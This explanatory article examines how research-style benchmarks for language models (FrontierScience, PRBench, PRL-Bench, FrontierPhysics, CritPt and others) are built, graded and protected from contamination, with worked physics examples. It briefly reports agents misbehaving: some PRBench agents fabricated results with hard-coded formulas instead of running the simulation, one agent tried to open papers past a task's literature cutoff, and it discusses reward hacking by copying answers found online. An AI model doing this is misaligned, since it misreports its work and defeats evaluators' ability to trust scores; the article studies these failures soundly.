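# Designing benchmark tasks that test whether language models can do research

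## What a research-style task is and how it differs from a closed-form question

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, so that researchers can compare models on the same work. For years most science benchmarks were exams made of closed-form questions, which are self-contained and have one short answer and a largely predictable way to reach it. More recently, several groups have built benchmarks from research problems instead. The model receives a scientific motivation and an objective, and must work out the method itself and produce a result that a grader can check. Much of the difficulty in designing such tasks comes from the conflict between leaving the method open and keeping the result checkable.

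### How a model gets a score

In the simplest case, the model writes an answer to a question, and a grader compares it with a reference answer stored in advance. A short program can do this if the answer is a letter or a whole number. A formula or a phrase can have many correct versions, so evaluators often use a judge model, a second language model that checks the submission against an answer key or a list of criteria. Outputs also vary from run to run, so engineers at Anthropic run several trials of each task.

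Research tasks need a more complex setup than closed-form questions. A model that has to run a simulation, for example, needs somewhere to run it, so evaluators turn it into an agent, a language model that acts repeatedly with tools such as a code interpreter, files or web search. The software that runs the agent and gives it those tools is the harness, and one complete attempt by one agent at one task is a rollout. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 56 such tasks that 42 physicists made from their own research projects. Each agent submits numerical results and a scientific manuscript. A deterministic verifier, a program that applies fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same output, checks the numbers. A judge model assesses the rest against a rubric, a list of separately judged criteria. A rollout passes only if the numbers are right and the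 work meets every criterion that the task's author marked as essential.

The main score is usually Pass@1, the average share of single attempts that pass. In November 2026 You and colleagues reported results for 22 models, including GPT-6 Astra, in 26 configurations. The configurations tried all 56 tasks three times, or 168 rollouts each, and the best passed 46, a Pass@1 of about 27%. The score reflects both the model and its harness, the software around it. The GPT models ran in Codex and the Claude models in Claude Code, so a difference between two leaderboard entries may come from the models or the harnesses.

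### Why exam questions stopped being enough

GPQA is a multiple-choice science exam that PhD-level experts wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. When it came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, against an expert baseline of 70%. Two years later, GPT-5.2 scored 92%. *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) cites this rise as a reason for building a new benchmark.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the model, lists six models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the exam, and all six are between 92.6% and 96.0%. The subset has 198 questions, according to *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026), so the best and worst of the six differ by about seven questions. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that top models score so high that it no longer separates them. These models can still differ widely on other tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are at opposite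 ends of the GPQA Diamond range, 3.4 points apart, but the same announcement reports scores of 21.4% for Claude Fable 5 and 64.6% for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of subtasks from scientific workflows.

Saturation is not the only problem with closed-form questions, but harder questions would fix that one, at least for a while. Some closed-form sets still leave room for improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, the four models with scores in OpenAI's table ranged from 57.2% to 65.0% with tools. Others are now saturated, like GPQA. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems. You et al. argue that models saturate benchmarks quickly when the tasks are closed-ended and have deterministic answers, but the Humanity's Last Exam scores suggest that the speed depends a good deal on the questions.

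Another complaint applies however hard the questions are. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRL-BENCH*, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from recent papers in *Physical Review Letters*, that even the hardest exams have explicit objectives, clear routes to the answer and reasoning that the author laid out beforehand. Scores on these exams are evidence of knowledge and general reasoning, but weak evidence that a model can plan, because there is little to plan. A question that lists the variables and names the quantity to solve for already determines most of the solution path, which is the sequence of methods and intermediate results that leads from the task statement to the answer.

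A good olympiad problem can take ingenuity, and often the whole difficulty is seeing which approach will work. But it seldom requires the solver to decide which of several quantities is worth computing first, whether an approximation is good enough to build on, or when to drop an approach that has already taken an afternoon. Researchers make these decisions all the time, and a model could be poor at them and still get 96% on GPQA.

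### The three properties of a research-style task

Zhang and colleagues want every task in PRL-Bench to have an exploration-oriented formulation, a long-horizon workflow and objective verifiability. Their terms also describe fairly well what other builders of research benchmarks want.

An exploration-oriented task states a motivation and a precise objective but not the method. The solver has to choose a theoretical framework, recall the relevant physics without a pointer to it, and revise the plan as intermediate results come in. Exploration orientation is therefore the property that targets planning. Because the objective is given, the task doesn't test whether the model can come up with a question worth asking. Wang and colleagues concede that their own benchmark, because its problem statements are constrained, measures reasoning towards a set goal and has little to do with proposing new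 hypotheses.

A long-horizon workflow is work of many steps in which later choices depend on earlier results. In PRL-Bench this typically means a mixture of analytical derivation and numerical computation under one scientific objective. Length tests whether a model can hold a line of work together, and it is less forgiving than it sounds. Suppose an agent gets each step right nine times in ten, and that errors are independent and never repaired. It will then finish a chain of twenty steps without error about 12% of the time. An exam made of three-step questions would show the same agent succeeding on 73% of them. So a model may look strong on short questions and weak on long ones with no difference at all in how well it handles a single step. (Real agents can notice and fix mistakes, and whether they do is one of the things a long task can reveal.)

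A task is objectively verifiable if it ends in something a grader can compare with a stored result. In PRL-Bench, this is a number, a formula or a discrete judgment. Unlike the other properties, objective verifiability doesn't test anything in the model. It is needed because two graders could otherwise disagree about the same submission, and the score would depend partly on who graded it.

Giving the solver more room to explore makes the answer harder to verify. Suppose the solver is told only to find out how strongly impurities reduce the conductivity of a material. Ten competent physicists might choose different models of the impurities, different approximations, and even different definitions of "strongly", and could easily produce ten defensible numbers. A single reference answer would match one or two of them, and the rest would be false negatives, meaning correct submissions that are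 graded as failed. The task's author can fix this by specifying the model, the parameter values and the approximation. Everyone then reaches the same number, but the solver no longer has to make several of the decisions that the task was supposed to test.

Zhang and colleagues try to include only as much information as a unique, checkable answer requires. This is still quite a lot, and their published sample task specifies the lattice size and a parameter of the simulation method. They admit that their tasks give more background than real research problems do, which makes the exploration easier. The tasks also leave out testing a hypothesis and finding it false, which takes up a large part of most research projects. You and colleagues describe the same balance, with tasks as open as possible without false negatives, and think that finding it takes the expertise of the original researchers.

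Another option is to leave the task statement loose and relax the grading instead. The grader then looks for signs of good work throughout a long answer, which makes the score less objective. FrontierScience uses both approaches, with a single checkable answer per question in one track and rubrics in another.

### FrontierScience's two tracks

OpenAI announced its FrontierScience benchmark in December 2025, and the paper followed in January 2026. The benchmark's Olympiad track contains closed-form questions, and its Research track contains subproblems that a PhD researcher might meet during a project.

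| | Olympiad track | Research track |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 42 former olympiad medallists or national team coaches | 45 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and professors |
| Public tasks | 100 | 60 |
| Subjects | Mostly physics and chemistry, less biology | Physics, chemistry and biology in equal parts |
| What the model submits | A number, an expression or a short phrase | A worked analysis |
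| Condition for success | Equivalent to the reference answer | At least 7 of 10 rubric points |
| GPT-5.2, January 2026 | 77% | 25% |

One of the sample Olympiad problems is set in a rotating frame. Two masses M₁ and M₂ sit on the x-axis a distance R apart, with their centre of mass at the origin. The solver has to find where on the negative x-axis a third mass would be in equilibrium. The answer must be in terms of R and α = M₂/(M₁ + M₂), keeping only the constant term and the term proportional to α.

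The route is standard. A body at rest in the rotating frame feels the gravity of both masses and the centrifugal force, and these have to cancel. Two masses that orbit each other at distance R must rotate at a rate given by Ω² = G(M₁ + M₂)/R³. With the unknown point at a distance rR from the origin, the balance of forces becomes

r = (1 − α)/(r − α)² + α/(r + 1 − α)²

For α = 0 the solution is r = 1. Substituting r = 1 + ε and keeping terms up to first order gives 1 + ε = 1 + (5/4)α − 2ε, so ε = (5/12)α. The reference answer is therefore the equilibrium point (−R[1 + (5/12)α], 0), known as the third Lagrange point. The problem statement defines α and includes a hint that it might be useful. A judge model checks only whether the submitted expression is equivalent to the reference answer.

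The sample physics problem from the Research track concerns a plasma, a gas of charged particles, in a magnetic field. Its electrons have different temperatures along the field and across it. The solver has to derive the dispersion relation, the formula that links a wave's frequency to its wavelength, for electrostatic waves that travel across the field, and then recover from it the known result for a cold plasma and the first correction for temperature. The rubric spreads its ten points over the derivation, so an answer that goes wrong in one place can still get seven. The general dispersion relation is worth one point, as is the thermal correction to the first harmonic. The condition under which the wave becomes unstable is worth 1.5 points, and recognising which sign of a certain term drives the instability is worth half a point.

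Wang and colleagues intended each Research task to take at least three to five hours, but they timed no experts and ran no human baseline. Confusingly, their guidelines for problem writers give the same three to five hours as the time a problem takes "to draft".

The plasma problem is more open than the Lagrange point problem, but by less than the names of their tracks suggest. The solver is instructed to consider only the first two harmonics, much as the olympiad statement specifies which powers of α to keep, and one of the ten rubric points is for making this restriction. The problems differ mainly in the amount of algebra and the physics one has to know.

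*Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) includes a much looser sample problem in chemistry, along with part of its rubric. The solver has to analyse how a dye molecule, nickel phthalocyanine, changes when chemists modify the nitrogen atoms that bridge its ring, and to explain the synthesis that makes this possible. One rubric point is for a particular reaction, a thiolate-mediated tetramerization, and the effect of the accompanying metal ion's size. Several others concern a ring with 16 π-electrons. Neither the reaction nor the number of electrons is given in the problem statement. The sample response discussed rings with 20 or 22 electrons instead and got zero for the synthesis. Perhaps a very good chemist could reason towards the 16-electron ring, but it is hard to see how anyone would deduce the thiolate route without having come across the chemistry.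 So the task is open, but even a model that plans well can fail it through not knowing one piece of the literature.

### Why the 52-point gap does not measure openness

GPT-5.2 scored 77 on FrontierScience's Olympiad track and 25 on its Research track, but the tracks differ in too many ways for the gap to be a good measure of the effect of open-endedness. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* more or less treated it as one, writing that GPT-5.2 "crashed dramatically" on open-ended research tasks. It also described the problems as the kind that occupy PhD researchers for weeks, though they were designed to take hours. The scores themselves are reasonably solid, since Wang and colleagues averaged 20 trials on the Olympiad track and 30 on the Research track, without browsing, and other models show a similar drop.

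The two tracks also differ in subject matter and depth. The Olympiad track leans towards physics and chemistry because questions with a checkable expression as the answer are easier to write in those subjects. The proportions probably matter little, since Wang and colleagues found broadly comparable performance across subjects within each track. Olympiad questions cover topics that are common in international competitions, while the Research tasks come from their authors' own specialities. Typical failures in the transcripts included trouble with niche concepts and factual errors, as well as faulty logic and miscalculation. More knowledge would have fixed some of these failures without any improvement in planning.

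Grading differs as well. The Olympiad track grades only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning passes, while a sound derivation with a slip in the last line fails. On the Research track, an answer worth 6.5 points fails just as a blank one would. At a pass rate of 25%, many of the failed answers could therefore be mostly right. Wang and colleagues expect noise in the rubric grading to make the highest attainable score lower on the Research track than on the Olympiad track. Nobody has graded human experts with the same rubrics, so it is also unclear what a competent specialist would score, and it could be well under 100%.

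The score gap between the Olympiad and Research tracks also depends on how the questions were selected. The benchmark's developers tested draft questions on OpenAI's internal models. If a model answered an Olympiad question correctly, the question's writer had to change it before it could be used. If a model scored highly on a Research problem's rubric, the developers discarded the problem or substantially rewrote it. Only the Olympiad filter had a clear cutoff, and the two filters removed easy questions at different rates. The later selection was also uneven: the public set keeps 100 of more than 500 Olympiad questions and 60 of more than 200 Research questions. A stricter filter on one track or a milder one on the other could have made the gap 30 points or 70 without changing how open the Research tasks are.

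Research scores have risen considerably since January. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), an August report on an agent system of the same name, lists GPT-5.2 at 25.2%, GPT-5.5 at 33.9% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 55.0%. The Apodex system scored 55.0% as a single agent and 63.3% when a lead agent could delegate work to others, a gain equivalent to five of the 60 tasks from changing only the harness. These scores are only loosely comparable with January's, because the Apodex runs used tools and the tasks had been public for eight months. That is long enough for contamination, in which a task's answer reaches the model through training data or search. Wang and colleagues kept the remaining questions private to watch for this. Still, a rise from 25% to 63% on the same 60 tasks makes it hard to believe that the January score reflected a fixed limit on what models can do with open problems.

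The August figures also show how much the pass rate depends on the seven-point threshold. Between the two Apodex runs, the mean rubric score rose from 6.7 to 6.9 out of ten, and the pass rate rose by 8.3 percentage points. When averages are that close to the threshold, a small improvement can move many answers across it.

Measuring openness alone would require two versions of the same problem, one with the method and one without it, that have the same answer and grading. The two tracks of FrontierScience contain different problems by different authors, so comparing them does not measure openness alone.

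## Choosing a research problem and keeping its answer out of reach

A research task needs an answer that the grader has and the agent doesn't. This is hard to arrange because the answers that are easiest to trust are in published papers, which a model may have read in training or may find with a web search. Benchmark authors take their problems from four kinds of source: a paper the agent is given, a recent paper it isn't given, the task author's own projects, and research directions that nobody has published. The choice of source largely determines what a benchmark can test and how long its answers stay secret.

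### Reproducing a paper the agent can read

*PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 tasks in which the agent receives the full text of a physics paper, writes the code from scratch and tries to reproduce the numerical results. More than 20 research groups at Peking University supplied the tasks, which cover 11 subfields. To qualify, a paper had to depend on substantial computation that could finish within a few hours, contain enough figures or tables to check against (typically five to ten), and explain the key steps of its method without relying on other papers. Experts then reproduced every paper, and another expert checked each reproduction.

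A problem like this has an answer, because someone has already obtained it twice. The age of the paper hardly matters, since the agent is supposed to read it. The agent can't see the experts' code and data, which the software copies into the container only after the agent has finished. To skip the computation, an agent would have to read numbers off the published figures or make them up, and some agents did make them up. In one condensed-matter task, the agent's program never carried out the main stage of the simulation. It drew its curves from exponential formulas with hard-coded constants, and several of the results were wrong by orders of magnitude.

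The drawback is that the paper already contains most of the planning. You et al. make this objection to reproduction benchmarks in general, and the PRBench scores are consistent with it. In March 2026 the best agent, GPT-5.3-Codex in the Codex harness, scored 78% for understanding the method and 21% for the accuracy of its data. None of the six configurations reproduced any paper to the required standard, which was above 90% on every dimension. PRBench is therefore hard, but it mainly tests whether an agent can turn a known method into working code.

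Some decisions remain, because papers seldom give every starting value or convergence criterion. Qiu and colleagues found that agents tended to fill such gaps with the most common choice. On an older paper about quarks, one agent assumed the symbol k meant a parameter that modern simulation software writes as κ, but the paper used k for something else. In that case, what the model had learned in training made the task harder.

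### Converting a recent paper

PRL-Bench also starts from published work, but the model doesn't see the source paper. Its tasks are based on 100 theoretical and computational papers published in *Physical Review Letters* between August 2025 and March 2026. The selection excluded papers that were mainly experimental or that needed large datasets, heavy computing or specialised simulation software. More than ten experts helped turn the papers into tasks, and experts then cross-checked the results.

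Converting recent journal papers into tasks yields many tasks with fairly little effort. Editors at a selective journal have already decided that the questions matter, and referees have read the derivations. But other people have had little time to find mistakes in a paper that is a few months old, and a mistake in the paper can become a mistake in the reference answer. People who convert someone else's paper also can't tell from the text which approaches the researchers tried and dropped, or whether a different approximation would have worked just as well, so they can easily write a task that marks correct work as wrong.

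### Using the author's own projects

The people who did the research do know these things. FrontierPhysics (You et al.) therefore accepted tasks only from physicists who could show, with evidence such as papers or patents, that they had carried out the project themselves. Contributors also had to supply a timeline and report the time they had spent, which had to be at least two weeks. Most projects were probably much larger, since the average was about 270 days per task. That is presumably calendar time, because the total was more than 8,000 hours, or roughly 140 hours for each of the 56 tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks that looked AI-generated, specialists in related fields reviewed the rest, and six physicists made the final decision. They accepted 56 of 182 submissions, or 31%.

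Smaller problems can come from the same source. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, had more than 50 physicists write 71 challenges based on their own research, each about as hard as a warm-up project for a new graduate student. Some draw on failed trials and tedious intermediate calculations, which rarely appear in papers and only an insider could supply.

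All this takes a lot of expert time. CritPt challenges took more than 40 hours each on average, so the full set took at least 2,800 hours. Coverage also depends on who volunteers. FrontierPhysics has twelve tasks in condensed matter physics and only four in chemical physics, which reflects who contributed more than it reflects the field.

### Taking a direction nobody has published

The last option is to choose a question whose answer hasn't been published. For *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers. Each follow-up had to be unpublished, as far as the scientist knew, and worth publishing if done well. Each source paper had to have purely computational experiments and a first or last author willing to help build the task. Eight of the papers date from 2024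 or earlier and had to be well cited. The other seven were submitted in 2026, too recently for citations to mean much, so selection relied on the scientists' judgment instead. The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and writes a new paper.

About half of the directions are exploratory. In one, the agent has to decide which experiment would show how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. This source is the closest of the four to real research. But there is no reference answer, so grading has to rely on conditions the scientist wrote in advance.

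No one knows whether every direction works, either. One task is to cut the number of random probes that a training method needs without losing quality, and if that is impossible, no agent can pass. In 2026, nine agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, made 135 submissions, and none met all the conditions. Impossible targets are not the main explanation, though, because 90 of the papers did not match their own code.

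### How an answer reaches the model

Contamination through training happens when the model's training data includes the source paper, a preprint of it or its code, so the model may remember the result. The benchmark itself can later leak in the same way, since many authors put their tasks online. Contamination through search happens during the test, when the agent finds and reads the paper. This can happen even if the paper was published after the model's training data ended, and the agent can then copy a number that it could never have derived.

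A hint is enough to spoil an exploration-oriented task. If the model has seen an abstract that names the successful method, the calculation may still be hard, but the model no longer has to decide which method to try, which is what the task was supposed to test.

| Benchmark | Where the solution is | What the agent can look up |
|---|---|---|
| PRBench | In the paper the agent receives | The supplied files |
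| PRL-Bench | In a recent paper the agent does not receive | Nothing |
| FrontierScience | In an original answer key, public for 160 questions | Nothing |
| CritPt | In an original answer key, private for 70 of 71 challenges | Nothing in some runs, the web in others |
| FrontierPhysics | In the author's files, and also in print for 18 of 56 tasks | The literature, with limits in some tasks |
| Into the Unknown | Nowhere, as far as the scientists know | The web |

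Measuring how much contamination raises scores is difficult. *FIRE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents try to rediscover published findings, compared tasks from before and after each model's training cutoff. If models were remembering the papers, they should have done better on the older ones. The benchmark uses F1 scores, which combine the share of an agent's claims that are correct with the share of the correct claims it found. GPT-5 scored higher on newer papers than older ones in hard tasks (31.0 against 22.6) but much lower in medium tasks (23.1 against 44.5). The smaller model o4-mini also scored higher on newer papers in hard tasks, but about the same in medium tasks and lower in easy ones (42.1 against 58.9).

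The benchmark's developers correctly conclude that the older tasks have no consistent advantage. But splitting only about 40 tasks by difficulty and date leaves fewer than seven per group on average. In groups that small, one or two unusual tasks can change the average a lot. The comparison would probably miss a moderate effect, so it is weak evidence that contamination doesn't matter.

### Recent, altered and private problems

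Recent papers protect a benchmark only against models whose training data ended before the papers appeared. Physicists tend to post preprints months before journal publication, so a paper from the August 2025 issue may have been online since the spring. A model with training data up to the middle of 2026 could have been trained on all 100 papers behind PRL-Bench. Its creators can keep replacing old tasks with new ones, but then the scores of this year's models and last year's come from different tests.

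Altering a problem keeps its answer out of reach for longer. Zhu and colleagues want CritPt problems to be solvable from public knowledge but impossible to answer by searching. Some change the conditions of a published result, others apply a known method to a new system, and others ask for an intermediate step that the paper skips. The one challenge they have published with its solution uses a standard quantum error-detection scheme that stores two logical qubits in four physical ones. The solver has to work out how faithfully a particular circuit prepares a state, as a function of the error rate p. The scheme is easy to look up, but a search would not have found the answer, which is one minus a ratio of two fifth-degree polynomials in p with coefficients such as 253952/50625.

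No published result confirms the answer to an altered problem, so the task author has to derive it and other experts have to check it. The altered problem may also no longer be worth solving. Zhu and colleagues point out that such niche results are unlikely to appear in later publications, which keeps them secret, but this is partly because few people need them.

Whatever the source, the author can keep some of the material private. Wang and colleagues did this with most of their FrontierScience questions. They also asked contributors not to publish their research problems elsewhere, and reviewers checked that problems inspired by existing work did not directly overlap with it. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones. However, the two sets may have differed in difficulty from the start, because experts chose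 the public questions in a final review, not at random. Outsiders can't make the comparison, because OpenAI holds the private questions. OpenAI also develops some of the models it would be checking.

CritPt addresses that problem with a server that grades submissions without revealing the answers. The server accepts only complete sets of 70 answers, allows ten submissions per account per day and returns a single accuracy figure. A user could still cheat by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score changed, but the limits make this slow. The server keeps only the answers secret, and testing a closed model still requires sending the questions to its developer's servers.

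### Switching off search

PRL-Bench gives models a code interpreter but disables all search tools, because an agent could otherwise find the paper its task came from. Disabling them takes no effort and prevents all leaks through search, but a model could still have seen the paper in training.

Withholding search also takes literature review out of the test. Researchers look up what other people have tried, borrow methods and check their formulas. A model without search must do all of this from memory, so the test favours models that remember a lot of physics over models that would know where to look. In April 2026, choosing the wrong physical model or formula was the largest category of error for most of the six models on PRL-Bench, at 47% of errors for GPT-5.4 and 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark's developers attribute such errors mainly to a lack of domain knowledge. They may be right,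 but a physicist who wasn't sure of a formula would look it up, and the scores don't show how many of these errors a literature search would have prevented.

Some failures can appear only when search is on. FrontierPhysics agents are expected to read the literature, and You et al. found literature mistakes in 27% of the 143 rollouts that GPT-6 Astra failed. The agents missed papers that the task's author considered essential, or cited papers that did not support their claims. One task asks for the point at which a chain of atoms changes from a disordered to an ordered state. The agent has to learn from earlier work how the relevant quantities scale near such a transition, and which approximation is good enough for this chain. Turning search off would make this a different and rather odd task.

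CritPt's problems have no source paper to find, and web search raised GPT-5's score on them only slightly. In September 2025, GPT-5 solved 5.7% of the challenges without tools, 10.6% with a code interpreter, and 12.6% with both a code interpreter and web search. Zhu and colleagues take the small gain as confirmation that their problems are hard to solve by searching. The result is consistent with that, but two percentage points is seven of 350 attempts, which could easily be chance, and a small gain might also mean that GPT-5 was poor at using what it found. The result is also very weak evidence about PRL-Bench, where a search could turn up the whole solution.

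### FrontierPhysics's 18 published tasks

The problem is most acute in FrontierPhysics, which can't turn off search because part of the grade is for using the literature. Contributors have published the research behind 18 of its 56 tasks. Four of those tasks come from papers in *Nature*, which are easy to find.

You and colleagues state no general ban on looking for these papers. Their main defence is to catch abuse afterwards. The judge model reads the full record of each rollout and checks, among other things, for reward hacking, meaning attempts to get the score without doing the work. They classify finding the answer online and copying it as reward hacking. They give no example, and the physicists who labelled all 168 GPT-6 Astra rollouts by hand recorded no such case.

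A few tasks add their own restrictions. One in quantum cryptography sets a cutoff date for the literature, and in one rollout the agent tried to open later papers. Another, about modelling a battery cell, forbids the agent to download certain measured curves. The judge model then marked agents down for not having those curves, though they had also made mistakes.

Copying is easier to detect than reusing a paper's method. An agent might find the original paper, read how the physicists solved the problem, and then repeat the work itself. It would have copied nothing and done the kind of literature search that the rubrics reward, but it would have skipped most of the planning. A model that remembers the paper from training would leave even less evidence of having done this.

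A simple check for leakage would be to compare the pass rates on the 18 published tasks and the other 38, but You and colleagues do not report these rates. Their figures do limit how much leakage could explain. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in November 2026, passed 25 different tasks at least once. At most 18 of these were published, so it passed at least seven based on unpublished research. Finding or remembering the paper therefore cannot explain all of its success, though it could still explain a good part of it.

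### The sciences these rules leave out

Almost every rule for choosing problems favours research that can be done on a computer. PRL-Bench's exclusions would have ruled out the first direct detection of gravitational waves, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2016. Lee and colleagues require that an agent be able to do the whole follow-up in code, and PRBench limits the computation to a few hours. FrontierPhysics does include experimental physics, but in the task about the chain of atoms the apparatus is a program that simulates at most three atoms. Zhu and colleagues say that a model can design or interpret an experiment for CritPt but can't run the equipment.

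The tasks also cover a narrow range of subjects. Of the 332 tasks in PRBench, PRL-Bench, CritPt, FrontierPhysics, Into the Unknown and the Research track of FrontierScience, at least 277 are in physics. Only 20 are in biology, all from FrontierScience, and they require a written analysis. None of the tasks involves growing cells, recruiting patients, doing a season of fieldwork or repairing an instrument.

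So a high score on these benchmarks would be evidence that an agent can do theoretical and computational research, mostly in physics, but only weak evidence that it can do research in general. An agent that makes a mistake in a simulation can fix it and run the program again in minutes. In a laboratory, the same mistake might waste a month and use up the last of a sample, so choosing what to try first matters much more. A low score is also weak evidence about other fields, since an agent that fails at quantum field theory might still be useful to an ecologist.

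Tasks drawn from finished research are also biased towards projects that worked. Almost every published paper describes a project that got a result, and the contributors to FrontierPhysics had finished their projects before they wrote the tasks. An agent that knows this can assume that the problem has a solution and that persistence will lead to it. Researchers can't assume that, and much of their skill lies in recognising early that an idea won't work. Of these benchmarks, only Into the Unknown sets problems whose outcomes nobody knew, and they may not stay unknown for long, because Lee and colleagues have put the agents' papers and working records online. The next agent with web access can begin by reading 135 earlier attempts.

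## Writing the task statement: what to specify and what to leave open

Once a task author has a problem and a secret answer, they must write the text that the agent will read. Too much detail turns the task into a closed-form question. If the text leaves too much open, competent solvers answer different questions, and the grader can't tell good work from bad.

### From motivation to method

An author can write the statement in five steps:

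1. State the motivation, meaning why anyone would want the result. This helps the solver judge which effects matter and which it can neglect.
2. Fix the objective, usually a quantity to calculate or a target to reach.
3. List the inputs that the solver receives and the outputs that it must submit, with units and file formats.
4. Fix every convention that changes the answer, such as the sign of a quantity, the treatment of boundaries or the required precision.
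5. Remove the method. This means deleting named techniques, intermediate formulas and hints about what to calculate first, and then checking that none of them survive elsewhere in the text.

A final check, which is easy to forget, is whether the motivation in the task statement gives away the choice of method. PRL-Bench's published sample task is on the quantum physics of fields on a lattice. Its opening paragraph says that the traditional Monte Carlo approach struggles with some problems of this kind and that tensor networks avoid one of the main difficulties, so the solver no longer has to choose between the two.

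Leaving the method out of the task statement is easiest when the objective is a score. *ResearchGym*, a benchmark made from five machine-learning papers, keeps each paper's datasets, scoring code and baseline methods, and withholds only the method the paper proposed. The agent has to beat the baselines on the paper's metrics. Any method that does so succeeds, so the statement doesn't need to specify one.

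### A test for each detail

For most other tasks, the author has to decide about each detail separately, based on whether it determines what counts as an answer or how to reach one. If two competent researchers could make different choices about a detail, do everything else correctly, and still get different final answers, the task statement has to include the choice. Otherwise, the author can leave it out.

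The task statement also has to include facts that nobody could deduce, such as the power of a particular laser, unless the solver can measure them.

Sometimes the method is part of the result. One FrontierPhysics task, on the electronic structure of layered materials, asks for a general procedure for reducing a complicated model to a simpler one. GPT-6 Astra got every number right, but it mostly used a symmetry argument too specialised for this class of models. Two of its three rollouts failed. Requiring a general procedure restricts the choice of method, but the requirement belongs in the task statement because a procedure that works only in special cases is a different and less useful result.

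### One problem in three versions

Suppose a biologist wants to know whether a long chain molecule could block a narrow pore. With the method included, an invented task might read:

> A chain molecule consists of 600 rigid segments, each 1 nm long. Each segment points in a random direction, independently of the others, and segments may overlap. Find the molecule's radius of gyration in nanometres, to within 1%. This is the square root of the mean squared distance of the 601 segment endpoints from their centroid, averaged over all shapes of the chain. To calculate it, start from the mean squared distance between two endpoints, which is 1 nm² times the number of segments between them. Average this over all pairs of endpoints, halve it and take the square root.

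The last two sentences contain the whole solution. Two endpoints have about 200 segments between them on average, half of that is 100, and the square root of 100 gives the answer, 10.0 nm.

The second version is the same text without those two sentences. A solver can now derive the formula, or write a program that generates thousands of random chains and measures them. Both methods give 10.0 nm. The problem is still far too easy to count as research, but the solver has to find a method.

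The task statement needs to specify when to take the square root, because someone who took the root for each shape and then averaged would get 9.7 nm, which is outside the 1% tolerance. It also needs to specify that the chain may overlap itself. Real molecules can't pass through themselves, and a chain that avoids itself spreads out, so its radius is larger.

In the third version, the objective is too vague:

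> A chain molecule consists of 600 rigid segments, each 1 nm long, with flexible joints between them. How large is it?

Even solvers who all assume that segments can overlap could defend several answers:

| What the solver takes "how large" to mean | Answer |
|---|---|
| Length of the molecule when pulled straight | 600 nm |
| Root-mean-square distance between its two ends | 24.5 nm |
| Radius of gyration, with the root taken after averaging | 10.0 nm |
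| Radius of gyration, with the root taken for each shape | 9.7 nm |

If the reference answer is 10.0 nm, three of these careful solvers fail. Yet the vague version is the closest to what the biologist would ask, and deciding which kind of size matters for a pore is scientific work. The second version makes that decision for the solver so that a program can check the answer.

### A FrontierPhysics task in detail

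You et al. want their task statements to resemble the instructions the head of a research group might give at the start of a project. A statement can suggest questions to answer or directions to explore, but not a method. Their main example is rydberg-ising-critical-point, the task about a chain of atoms. The agent first has to read a one-page research proposal.

The proposal describes a row of strontium atoms that a laser can excite into a Rydberg state, a highly excited state in which atoms interact strongly. An excited atom can stop its neighbours from becoming excited, an effect called blockade. The experimenter can vary the laser's detuning Δ, the difference between its frequency and the frequency the atoms absorb. The agent has to find the critical detuning Δc at which the chain changes from a disordered state to an ordered one in which excited and unexcited atoms alternate.

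| | What the proposal states | What the agent has to decide or find out |
|---|---|---|
| System | Evenly spaced atoms, a chain with free ends, a laser strength of 2π × 6 MHz, a blockade between nearest neighbours | Any other properties that a model of the chain needs |
| Apparatus | A simulated device and a guide to its interface | What to measure on it |
| Objective | The critical detuning Δc, to a target precision | The type of phase transition and its critical exponents |
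| Quantity to track | The order parameter σ, with its formula, at the centre of the chain | How σ depends on detuning and chain length near Δc |
| Calculation | An accurate model that the agent can simulate at large sizes | The model, the algorithm and the chain lengths |
| Paper | A discussion of the reasoning and the literature | Which earlier work matters |

The task statement should define the order parameter, which measures how strongly neighbouring atoms alternate. The formula is σ_j = (−1)^j (n_j − n_{j+1}), where n_j is the probability that atom j is in the Rydberg state. Another physicist might average over the whole chain instead of looking at the centre. That wouldn't change Δc, but it would change the values of σ for chains of 21 and 27 atoms, which the deterministic verifier also checks.

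The proposal contains none of the physics that leads to the solution. The agent has to learn that the transition is of the same type as in the Ising model, a simple model of magnetism, which means that σ at the critical point shrinks with chain length L roughly as L^(−1/8). The agent can multiply σ by a factor that cancels the shrinkage, plot the result against detuning for two chain lengths, and look for the point where the curves cross. Because the chain has free ends, the right factor is sin(π/(L+2))^(−1/8), not the more familiar L^(1/8). Between 7 and 11 atoms, the first factor grows by 4.6% and the second by 5.8%, a large enough difference to move the crossing. The crossing also drifts as the chains get longer, so the agent has to extrapolate.

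The device simulates at most three atoms, so the agent also needs its own model for longer chains. The simplest blockade model is too crude here because the interaction between neighbours isn't much stronger than the laser's effect on each atom. A model that includes the next order of corrections is better, and the agent can use it to simulate chains of up to about 30 atoms.

The required outputs reveal a little of this route. The verifier checks Δc and a rescaling ratio for lengths 7 and 11, so an agent that has to report the ratio can guess that it should rescale and compare chains of those lengths. Requiring intermediate results makes the work easier to check, but listing them also gives the agent a partial outline of the solution.

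### The rule against over-specification

Before You et al. accept a task, a physicist from a closely related field checks that the statement isn't over-specified, meaning that it doesn't contain anything a competent researcher should already know or be able to work out. Under this rule, the Rydberg proposal leaves out the exponent 1/8 and the correction for free ends, although they would save the agent a lot of work.

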